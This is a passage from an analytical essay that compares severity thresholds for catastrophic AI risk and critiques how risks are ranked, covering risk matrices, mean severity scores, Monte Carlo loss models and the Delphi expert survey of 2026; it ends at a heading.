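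OpenAI sets a much higher bar for itself in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says a high bar helps the worst risks get the attention they deserve. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties. The threshold there is more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses. These numbers follow California's, although the state's law also counts serious injuries. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach, so the company now works with two definitions.

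| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | One incident |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million | Not specified |
| Delphi study, level 5 | More than 1 million dead | $100 billion or more | $100,000 | Harm over five years |

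The $100 million figure for OpenAI assumes 2,000 people and $200 billion, the smallest numbers that fit the wording. Even so, the implied trade-off between people and money differs about a thousandfold between OpenAI's definition and the Delphi scale. A risk that mainly costs money reaches the Delphi threshold long before a comparably serious risk to life does, whereas under OpenAI's definition the risk to life reaches the threshold long before the financial one.

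The labels are as inconsistent as the numbers. An AI-enabled attack that killed 60 people could count as "catastrophic" in California, but it would not be "severe" under OpenAI's older framework and would be "substantial" on the Delphi scale. The UK's risk register uses "moderate" for events with up to 200 deaths.

Some of these differences are reasonable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These duties cost developers fairly little, so it makes sense for them to apply early. A rule that forced a company to withdraw a model would need a stronger justification. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident is harder to defend. If one model helped criminals steal $1,000 from each of two million people in separate frauds, the loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

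The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the definition of "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act, which covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code sets no threshold in deaths or dollars, and companies that sign it define their own levels of risk. It can therefore include harmful manipulation, such as a campaign to distort an election, which may kill nobody and destroy no property. The laws in California and New York have no threshold for damage to democracy. But two companies can follow the European code and disagree about how much manipulation is too much, which is harder for a court to judge than whether 50 people were harmed.

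### The worst area or the average

Most harms fall into several areas at once. A cyberattack on a hospital can kill patients, cost money and expose medical records. According to MIT FutureTech, the Delphi experts were to use the highest level that applied in any area. Another method is to score every area and take the average.

Scoring risks by their worst area can rank them in the opposite order from scoring them by their average across areas. Suppose an engineered pathogen scores 5 for physical harm and 1 in the other nine areas, while a biased system for paying benefits scores 3 in all ten. The pathogen ranks higher by worst area, 5 to 3, but lower by average, 1.4 to 3. Averaging can understate the severity of a mass killing that does little damage in other areas, such as privacy.

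Weighting the factors reduces this effect but does not remove it. *AIRA-F*, a scoring proposal on the online forum LessWrong, gives double weight to three of its seven factors, including physical safety. Physical safety then makes up 19% of the total weight (2 of 10.5 units), so low scores on the other factors can still outweigh it.

Scoring by the worst area gives a risk that reaches level 4 in only one area the same score as a risk that reaches level 4 in all ten. The method also depends heavily on the anchors being equivalent, because the area with the easiest threshold will often decide the score. A leak of personal data on two million people is at level 4 for privacy, and an attack that kills 200,000 people is at level 4 for physical harm. Mylius avoided claiming that such levels were equal, but scoring by the worst area assumes that they are.

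For ranking catastrophic risks, scoring each risk by its worst area is still better than averaging across areas, since an average hides the harms that the ranking should find. But the anchors for different areas need to match much more closely than they do on the Delphi scale. Publishing the score for each area would also let readers apply their own weights.

### What the scale leaves out

No area on the Delphi scale covers harm to individual animals. The environmental anchors include species extinction and ecosystem collapse, but not the suffering that an AI-run farm could cause to millions of pigs. Saeri and colleagues say their study probably undercounts such risks.

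The scale has no anchors for harm to AI systems either, although "AI welfare", the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, was one of the 24 risks. The survey told experts to use the anchors for human and civil rights and adjust them where appropriate. Many found this hard, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of how much the risk mattered. When asked who was responsible, experts also disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people.

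One participant put the chance of developing AI systems that can suffer at about one in a million, but thought the suffering could then be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming so far. The scale cannot capture this view, because the participant could only assign a tiny probability to level 5, as if the harm were no worse than a $100 billion loss. Another participant expected harm from people making bad decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems had welfare. Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare ratings out of their main charts, reported them in a supplement, and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

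The Delphi scale also leaves out some human harms. The incident scale it descends from has since grown to 13 areas, with MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker still rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up gradually, such as job losses. The Delphi question could include gradual harms, but Saeri and colleagues think experts may have found it easier to picture a security disaster reaching each severity level than a slow economic change doing so.

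### Scale, scope and irreversibility

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, use three measures of how severe a harm is. *Scale* is how grave the harm is for those who suffer it. *Scope* is how many people it affects. *Irremediability* is the extent to which those people cannot be restored to a situation at least as good as before. A harm can be severe on any one of these measures.

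A case that Hoffmann and Frase describe shows why the distinction is useful. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-prediction system and wrongly accused thousands of families of child benefit fraud. It stopped their payments, and thousands of households fell into debt. The harm was modest in scope compared with a data breach that affects millions, but grave in scale because the families lost money they lived on. It was also only partly remediable, because repaying the benefits doesn't undo the years that children spent in poverty.

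The Delphi scale mixes these measures. Its privacy anchors are based mostly on scope, while its environmental anchors are based on whether damage is reversible. If one company leaked the passwords of 50 million people and another leaked the genetic data of 500,000, the Delphi scale would put the first leak at level 4 and the second at level 3. A separate score for irreversibility would rank the genetic leak higher, because people can change their passwords but not their genes.

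OpenAI considers irreversibility separately from severity when it decides which capabilities to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A severe harm that was slow and reversible would fail the last condition, however many people it affected.

Separate measures do not produce a single ranking, so someone still has to decide whether a permanent harm to a few people is worse than a temporary harm to many. Irreversibility alone is a poor guide to severity, since a small scar is permanent but less serious than a national banking crisis, which is usually temporary.

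The Delphi scale puts an epidemic that kills a million people, human extinction and authoritarian lock-in all at level 5, although they differ in whether society can recover. Societies have recovered from epidemics that large, but humanity could not recover from extinction, and authoritarian lock-in is by definition inescapable. Splitting level 5 by whether society can recover would add only one category and would not require agreement on the dollar value of a life.

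## Combining severity and likelihood into an order

Ratings of severity and likelihood don't produce a ranking by themselves. If one risk is worse and another is more likely, someone has to decide how much extra likelihood makes up for a milder harm. There are five common ways of doing this:

| Method | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Place each risk on a grid of likelihood and severity bands and read its priority from the cell | All risks in a cell deserve the same priority |
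| Product of scores | Multiply the number of the likelihood band by the number of the severity band | The numbers measure real sizes, so band 4 is twice as large as band 2 |
| Mean severity score | Multiply each severity level by its probability and add up the results | Each step up the scale makes the harm worse by the same amount |
| Expected loss | Multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results | All harms fit one unit, and every unit of loss matters equally |
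| Chance of catastrophe | Compare only the probabilities of passing a threshold | Harms above the threshold are equally bad, and harms below it don't count |

The UK's national risk register plots severity against likelihood in a matrix, NHS England multiplies the two scores, and Saeri and colleagues report a mean severity score and a chance of catastrophe.

The example of the invented health authority from the first section shows how much the method matters. The authority's three risks are below, with the UK register's likelihood bands and an invented impact scale. Impact band 1 means fewer than 10 deaths, and bands 2 to 5 start at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths.

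| Risk | Likelihood (band) | Deaths (band) | Product of bands | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic from a designed pathogen | 0.1% (1) | 10,000 (5) | 5 | 10 |
| Ransomware attack | 10% (4) | 50 (2) | 8 | 5 |
| Faulty AI tool for reading scans | 60% (5) | 5 (1) | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying the scores puts the ransomware attack first and ties the epidemic with the faulty tool. Ranking by expected deaths puts the epidemic first, with twice as many as the ransomware attack and more than three times as many as the tool.

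### Why multiplying scores goes wrong

Band numbers are ordinal, so they show the order of the bands but not the distance between them. Places in a race are also ordinal, since they don't show whether the runner-up lost by a second or a minute. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplying or adding such numbers has no defined meaning, although risk assessors routinely do both.

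In the UK register, each of the middle likelihood bands covers chances about five times as high as the band below. A risk in band 4 is therefore about 25 times as likely as one in band 2, but multiplying severity and likelihood scores treats it as only twice as likely.

This error places rare disasters too low in the ranking. Suppose that impact also rises fivefold from band to band. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 then has roughly the same expected loss as a risk with likelihood 3 and impact 3, because it is two bands lower in likelihood but two bands higher in impact. Multiplying the scores, however, gives 5 for the first risk and 9 for the second, so the rare disaster ranks well below the middling risk.

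Adding the scores would give both risks a 6. Adding scores can stand in for multiplying the real quantities, because multiplying quantities is the same as adding their logarithms, and band numbers behave like logarithms when each band is a fixed multiple of the one below. On the health authority's scale, deaths rise tenfold per band and likelihood fivefold, so each step of impact should count about 1.43 times as much as a step of likelihood (log 10 ÷ log 5). The epidemic would then score 8.2, the ransomware attack 6.9 and the tool 6.4, which ranks them in the same order as their expected deaths.

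Few organisations explain their arithmetic in this way. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6, with no reason for either number. Wall describes the weighted scores as multiplied, but the numbers in the cells are sums. If the scores had been multiplied, the weights would not have affected the order, because they would have scaled every score by 0.24. Under addition, a catastrophe that will "almost never" happen scores 2.8, the same as a highly likely event with marginal consequences.

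### What Cox showed about matrices

A matrix without scores avoids the multiplication, but it still groups very different risks together. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that a matrix doesn't order risks within the same cell. The five most severe risks in the Delphi study would all share a cell, because their chances of catastrophe, from 12.8% to 21.5%, lie in the UK register's 5–25% band.

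Matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose an attack on a power grid has a 6% chance of killing 1,100 people, and an engineered outbreak has a 4.9% chance of killing 9,000.

| Risk | Likelihood (band) | Deaths (band) | Product of bands | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a power grid | 6% (4) | 1,100 (4) | 16 | 66 |
| Engineered outbreak | 4.9% (3) | 9,000 (4) | 12 | 441 |

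Both risks are in the impact band for 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, but the attack's likelihood is just above the 5% border and the outbreak's is just below it. The attack therefore ranks higher, although the outbreak has nearly seven times the expected deaths. A matrix with colours instead of scores would produce the same error if the two cells had different colours.

Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military safety standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the one-ounce spill would count as negligible and get the lower priority. Yet that leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, more than five times as much as the other. AI-enabled scams could rank too low for the same reason if assessors rated the harm of a single scam.

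Better colouring cannot remove these errors completely, as the Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains. On a graph of likelihood against severity, risks with the same expected loss lie along a downward-sloping curve, while the borders of the cells are horizontal and vertical. The curves therefore cut through cells, and risks with equal expected loss end up with different colours.

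Cox set three minimum conditions for a risk matrix. Every risk in a red cell (top priority) should be larger than every risk in a green cell (lowest priority), a small increase in a risk should not move it straight from green to red, and equal risks should share a colour as far as the grid allows. For a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one colouring meets all three conditions. The cell for the highest likelihood and severity is red, the five cells in the lowest likelihood or severity band are green, and the other three are yellow. Two risks of different colours are guaranteed to be in the right order only if one is red and the other green, which happens about 12% of the time when both are placed on the grid at random.

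These conditions require every cell in the lowest likelihood band to be green, however severe the harm, which is awkward for catastrophic risks. The UK register's lowest band covers every likelihood below 0.2%, including one in a billion. Some disasters in that band have a tiny expected loss, so making the cell red would break Cox's first condition. But a 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths falls in the same cell, and its expected loss is 10,000 deaths. An organisation that wants to compare such risks needs either more bands below 0.2% or a method that doesn't use bands.

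### When a matrix does worse than a coin toss

Cox's most serious result is that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse harms tend to be less likely. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate Cox's example, which uses a two-by-two grid. Risks that are low on both measures are rated low, those that are high on both are rated high, and the rest are rated medium.

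Suppose both measures run from 0 to 1, with the border between low and high at 0.5, and that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. Here are four risks that fit this rule:

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating on the matrix | Severity × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every low-rated risk on this line has a product above 0.125, and every medium-rated risk has a product below 0.125. Following the matrix to compare a medium risk with a low one therefore always gives the wrong order, while tossing a coin would give the right order half the time.

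Severity and likelihood are probably negatively correlated among catastrophic risks, for several reasons. Vatanpour and colleagues note that safety work concentrates on serious hazards and makes them rarer. Larger versions of an event are also usually less likely than smaller ones, as with the small and large attacks on the invented hospital network. Selection strengthens the pattern, because people don't list risks that are both rare and trivial. The health authority's three risks show a perfect negative correlation, since their order by severity is the reverse of their order by likelihood.

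A negative correlation between severity and likelihood makes the worst errors possible but not certain. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Although the correlation was strong (−0.81), the matrix put the infections in the right broad order. Its lowest category, however, contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found a reversal only after they added four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice.

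Their test also depended on severity values they assigned themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. With those values, the TT virus, which they put in the lowest severity category, was 30 times as large a risk as HIV because it was so much more common among donors. If they had rated HIV 100 times higher, the order would have reversed. Checking a matrix against "real" risks therefore requires a defensible measure of severity, which the matrix itself lacked.

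Some catastrophic AI risks may not fit the pattern. If the Delphi experts are right that dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, that risk is both severe and fairly likely, and almost any matrix would give it a high priority. A reversal is more likely for disasters that experts consider improbable.

### How a mean score hides a catastrophe

The Delphi experts' percentages for each severity level contain much more information than a single rating, but averaging the level numbers discards much of that information. The average treats the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic.

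Suppose that levels 1 to 5 stand for 0, 0, 10, 10,000 and 10 million deaths, and that experts give two risks these probabilities:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 2.50 | About 2 million |
| Risk B | 0% | 9% | 50% | 40% | 1% | 3.33 | About 104,000 |

Risk A's mean score is (0.4 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.1 × 3) + (0.1 × 4) + (0.2 × 5) = 2.5. Its expected deaths are (0.1 × 10) + (0.1 × 10,000) + (0.2 × 10 million) = 2,001,001, almost all of them from level 5. Risk B has the higher mean because it will probably do moderate damage, but risk A has about 19 times as many expected deaths.

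The figure of 10 million is a guess. A different figure would change the size of the gap but is much less likely to change the order. Risk A has more expected deaths as long as a level 5 disaster kills more than about 16,000 people on average, and the Delphi scale starts level 5 at a million deaths.

The same effect appears in the Delphi results. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity, sorted by their chance of catastrophe under business as usual:

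| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The mean scores for false information and dangerous capabilities differ by only 0.05 points, but experts thought dangerous capabilities were about 1.7 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the true gap in expert opinion could be smaller.

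The averages are so close because experts expected false information to do more damage in the ordinary case. Without the catastrophic outcomes, false information averages about 3.21 and dangerous capabilities about 3.08. A newspaper regulator might reasonably care more about the ordinary case, but someone trying to prevent catastrophes should use the last two columns of the table and ignore the mean.

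Ranking risks by their chance of catastrophe doesn't distinguish between catastrophes of different sizes, because level 5 has no upper limit. A 20% chance of 1.1 million deaths therefore ranks above a 2% chance of 8 billion. Asking experts for the probability of passing several thresholds, such as 1 million, 100 million and 1 billion deaths, would reduce this problem without requiring them to estimate the worst case precisely.

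MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online chart of the Delphi results, plots expected severity against the likelihood of significant harm. The two measures overlap because expected severity already includes the likelihood of each severity level, so a risk likely to do great harm scores higher on both axes. A reader who multiplied the two values, as in a risk matrix, would count likelihood twice.

### How people read a matrix

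A well-designed matrix is of little use if readers misunderstand it. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well members of the British public understand risk matrices in two online experiments. Both used the UK register's likelihood bands and described two hypothetical flood risks. Participants answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two flood defences had reduced likelihood more.

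In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 1,426 people one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. People could usually read off a risk's position, but they struggled to compare risks. Average scores were between 7.2 and 7.8 out of 18 in all four groups. Only the logarithmic matrix group scored significantly higher than the text group, by about half a question.

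The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the axes. Some participants saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the 1 to 5 labels and 10.39 with the 1 to 625 labels. Part of this improvement came from questions that people could answer by reading the new labels directly, such as how many times more likely one risk was than another. But a clear improvement remained without those questions.

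This suggests that many readers take a scale of 1 to 5 at face value, even after someone has explained it. Multiplying the scores involves the same mistake. New labels take almost no effort to adopt, so the result is a good argument for using them. Still, people with the better labels got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong, and the experiments showed only one or two risks at a time, while the UK register has dozens.

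Participants also slightly preferred reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood when both cost the same and moved the risk by one cell. Each cell was a fivefold step, so either choice would have cut the expected loss by about the same amount. The preference averaged 0.09 on a scale from −1 (always likelihood) to 1 (always impact), and the format did not affect it.

Colour may distort choices more. *Which risk should I fix?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet summarising this research, reports that people favoured changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. A safety team could therefore prefer a small improvement that turns a cell from red to amber over a larger one that leaves it red. The leaflet advises against using colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. It also notes that the UK's 2020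 register adopted the logarithmic shape.

Most participants in the two experiments had never used a risk matrix, so professionals may do better. The minority with experience scored relatively high with the standard design, probably because they were used to it.

### Reasons to keep the matrix

Most organisations still use matrices despite these problems, and they have some good reasons. A matrix is quick to make, and it gets people from different departments to discuss what could go wrong and how well prepared they are. Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning it for this reason, although they think its results should inform a decision rather than determine it. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgments behind each rating, and warns that the categories cannot show how best to spend money on reducing risks.

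A matrix can also be useful as a chart, even if no one uses it to rank risks. For example, a planner can see that a pandemic is less likely than a flood but far worse, which a combined score of 12 would not show. This justification no longer applies once an organisation multiplies the severity and likelihood scores, or requires managers to deal with every red cell before any amber one.

One way to repair a risk matrix is to calculate the ranking before filling in the grid. Drinking-water safety planners in Alberta, Canada, assign numbers to each risk's frequency and consequence, multiply them, and use the result to place the risk on the grid, so the matrix only displays the ranking. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, this method probably avoids worse-than-random rankings, provided the numbers are sound.

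Even when data are scarce, likelihood can be given as a range, such as 1–20%. The range shows the uncertainty, and other people can check it and argue with it. People who defend matrices often say that there is too little data for anything more precise, and numbers can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But words are no safer, because readers fill in the numbers themselves. Sutherland and colleagues cite research in which intelligence analysts took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

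A matrix is probably good enough for a first sort of a long and varied list. It is a poor way to choose between the most serious AI risks, because they tend to end up in the same cell or in the lowest likelihood band, which has no lower limit.

### Estimating the losses directly

The main alternative is to estimate the quantities the bands stand for. Krisper recommends giving each quantity a range or a probability distribution and combining them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each quantity, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often losses of different sizes occur.

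Analysts can plot these results as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability of losing at least a given amount. In the earlier hospital example, a small attack has a 10% chance of cancelling 10,000 appointments, and a large one has a 1% chance of cancelling 120,000. If at most one of these attacks happens, the chance of losing at least 10,000 appointments is 11%, and the chance of losing at least 120,000 is 1%. The curve shows both possible losses, while the expected loss combines them into a single figure of 2,200 appointments.

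Whether a risk is significant depends on the decision-maker's preferences as well as the distribution of losses. Wall illustrates this with a simulation of earthquake costs over 20 years, which combines the number of earthquakes, their strength and the damage they cause to produce a range of total costs. Wall then adds a function for how strongly a decision-maker dislikes costs above a reference point. The risk counts as significant when that point is 20 on the model's cost scale, but not when it is above about 27.8, even though the earthquakes and their probabilities are the same. Expected loss leaves out such preferences because it treats every extra dollar or death as equally important.

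For AI, the larger obstacle is the lack of past cases. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early models will have to rely heavily on expert judgment, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses to estimate the risks of power plants. Experts may find it easier to judge one step in an attack than a whole catastrophe. Breaking the attack into steps can also show where it usually fails, and so which AI capability would make the most difference.

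Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, each for a different type of cyberattack. Every model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

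Modest increases in several factors can more than double the expected damage, because the factors are multiplied. In an invented example, 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 25%, the attempts per group by 40%, the chance of success from 5% to 6% and the damage per success by 10%, the expected damage rises to about $46 million. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the increase in risk across their models, and that no single one dominated.

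They first estimated the damage from attacks with little or no AI, using case studies and data on past threats. They then divided each attack into steps and asked how the chance of success would change if an AI system could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. They connected the steps in a network of probabilities and used a Monte Carlo simulation to carry the uncertainty through to the total.

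The AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The expected damage rose much further if AI could reliably solve every task in the two tests. AI's cyber abilities grew quickly in early 2026, so the higher estimate is probably more relevant now.

The evidence behind these numbers is still weak. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the risk models. For the others, the researchers used language models in place of experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. When the researchers compared the two methods, the language models often predicted smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and their estimates were less uncertain. The human experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions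 on the exact figures yet.

Even so, models like these have an advantage over a severity score of 3.49, because two experts who disagree about the total can find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and look for evidence on that point. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes five levels of analysis, from identifying the worst case to drawing a family of risk curves. The family of curves shows both the probabilities and how confident analysts are in them, so an analyst could see whether one risk exceeds another on nearly all plausible curves or only on some.

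The nine models measure economic damage from deliberate cyberattacks. Ranking those attacks against engineered epidemics would still require a monetary value for each death. The models' first factor is the number of attackers, which has no obvious equivalent when an AI system escapes human control by itself.

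## Asking experts, and how far to trust their answers

Rankings of catastrophic AI risks depend heavily on expert opinion because there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Before relying on one, a reader needs to know which experts answered and whether people like them tend to be right.

### How a Delphi study works

When specialists discuss a risk in a meeting, junior members may defer to senior ones, and the first number anyone mentions can pull the rest towards it. Researchers use the Delphi method to avoid this by keeping the experts apart:

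1. The researchers send each expert the same questions and definitions.
2. The experts answer on their own and explain their reasons.
3. The researchers send back everyone's answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts keep their answers or change them.
5. The researchers repeat steps 3 and 4, often once or twice, and report the final answers.

Experts sometimes disagree only because they interpret the question differently. One might rate fraud as minor, thinking of a single scam, while another rates it as severe, thinking of a year of scams worldwide. Once they have read each other's reasons, they can answer the same question. If their ratings still differ, they probably disagree about how severe fraud is.

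The method does little to correct errors that all the experts share. If they all wrongly assume that AI progress will slow down, reading each other's comments may bring their answers closer together without making them more accurate.

### Who took part in the 2026 study

Saeri and colleagues looked for people with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers, and used their professional networks. They could track responses only to the emails and nominations. Of the 826 people invited those ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants, about 109 of the 272, apparently came through the public form or professional networks, for which the response rate is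 unknown.

A low response rate can raise the average estimate if worried people are more likely to answer. Suppose the 20% who replied put the chance of catastrophe from a risk at 20% on average, and the other 80% would have said 5%. The average for everyone invited would then be 8%, less than half the published figure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts.

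The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and 68% of participants were men. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities, while only nine people worked at leading AI companies. Many participants also co-authored the paper, although the core research team designed the study and analysed the results. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the analysis.

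The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts saw anonymous comments and the spread of first-round answers, and could revise their ratings. They did the same in November with the second-round results. The survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

Experts spread 100 points over the five severity levels, with 15 points on "catastrophic" meaning a 15% chance of that outcome. The researchers then averaged the answers. Experts rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

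The feedback in the final round included an AI-written summary of the comments on each risk, with the full comments underneath. In the published example, on AI misalignment, some experts thought it could quickly become catastrophic, while others thought it implausible with current AI designs. An average of those views may match no expert's opinion. For example, if half the experts put the chance at 1% and half at 33%, the average would be 17%.

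### Which differences are large enough to trust

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030 under business as usual, where governments and organisations continue what they already do without adding AI-specific safeguards. The press release, *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken within*, describes what experts expect "if no action is taken", which sounds like a world with no safeguards.

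Saeri and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new panel at random from the real one, sometimes picking the same expert more than once, and recalculating the average. The interval shows how much the average depends on which experts happened to answer. It does not account for the possibility that worried people were more likely to join, or that the whole panel was wrong.

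The last column of this table uses those intervals to estimate how far each risk falls below dangerous capabilities:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Gap below dangerous capabilities, in percentage points (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | – |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 0.5 (−7 to 8) |
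| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 3.5 (−4 to 11) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 4.9 (−2 to 12) |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 8.7 (2 to 15) |

If an interval in the last column includes zero, a different sample of experts could easily have reversed the order. Only the interval for the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information clearly excludes zero. The two risks' own intervals overlap slightly, but their averages can still differ reliably. Weapons and cyberattacks also rank above false information, but only barely.

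Even these two differences are less certain than they look. Five risks make ten possible pairs, and comparing more pairs makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. With a standard correction for ten comparisons, neither difference would count as clear. On the other hand, the estimates treat the panels as separate, although many experts rated several risks. Comparing the answers of people who rated both risks in a pair might give a more precise result, and other researchers can check this because the study's data are public.

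The first four risks therefore belong in one tier, with false information probably below them. AI misalignment should probably join the top tier. It did not make the published top five, which Saeri and colleagues chose by mean severity. But they report that safeguards would cut its chance of catastrophe by about 8 percentage points, to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual, slightly higher than the figure for competitive dynamics. MIT's online chart sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe by default, so its order differs from the paper's.

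Like the bands of a risk matrix, tiers can separate two similar risks that fall on either side of a cutoff. Counting how often each risk ranks in the top five across the bootstrapped panels can avoid this problem. A risk that ranks there in 95% of the panels has a secure place, but 55% would leave its place uncertain.

The count of 18 risks is also uncertain. False information is one of the 18, but its interval extends below 10%. Saeri and colleagues say they use 10% only as a reference level, and that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. The project's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the count first among its findings without this warning.

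### How averages and answer boxes affect the percentages

The published percentages are means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and one puts it at 90%, the mean is 13.5% but the median, the middle answer, is 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, so using medians instead could change those estimates considerably.

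One reason to use the mean is that if one expert knows something the other nine don't, the median hides it. But a reader who sees "experts put the chance at 13.5%" will probably assume that most of them gave a number close to that. Publishing both the mean and the median would prevent this misunderstanding.

The format of the question may also have raised the lowest estimates. An expert who had no idea and divided the 100 points evenly would give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe. The averages vary, so the experts clearly did more than that, but someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance may still put a point or two in the top box just because it is there. One extra point makes a 0.1% risk look 11 times as likely, while barely changing a 21% risk. This may partly explain why no risk fell below 5%, even when experts assumed extra safeguards.

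### Different experts for different risks

Because the experts rated only their own fields, the ranking partly reflects differences between the panels rather than between the risks. If environmental specialists tend to give higher probabilities than transparency specialists do, environmental harm could rank above lack of transparency even if each group, asked to rate both, would have put them in the opposite order.

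People often choose a field because they think its problems are serious, and studying those problems every day may make them seem more likely. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may be especially worried about risks in their own areas, but they restricted who could give ratings because they wanted people with enough technical knowledge to tell the risks apart.

The study's data could partly test whether the risks scored differently because different people rated them. On average, participants claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, so many pairs of risks should share raters. If people who rated both dangerous capabilities and false information still rated dangerous capabilities higher, generous or cautious panels could not explain the difference. The comparison would be less reliable for risks with few raters, especially environmental harm, which had 34. Saeri and colleagues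 set a minimum of 10 raters per risk, which is low for estimating the chance of a rare outcome.

### A different order for top concerns

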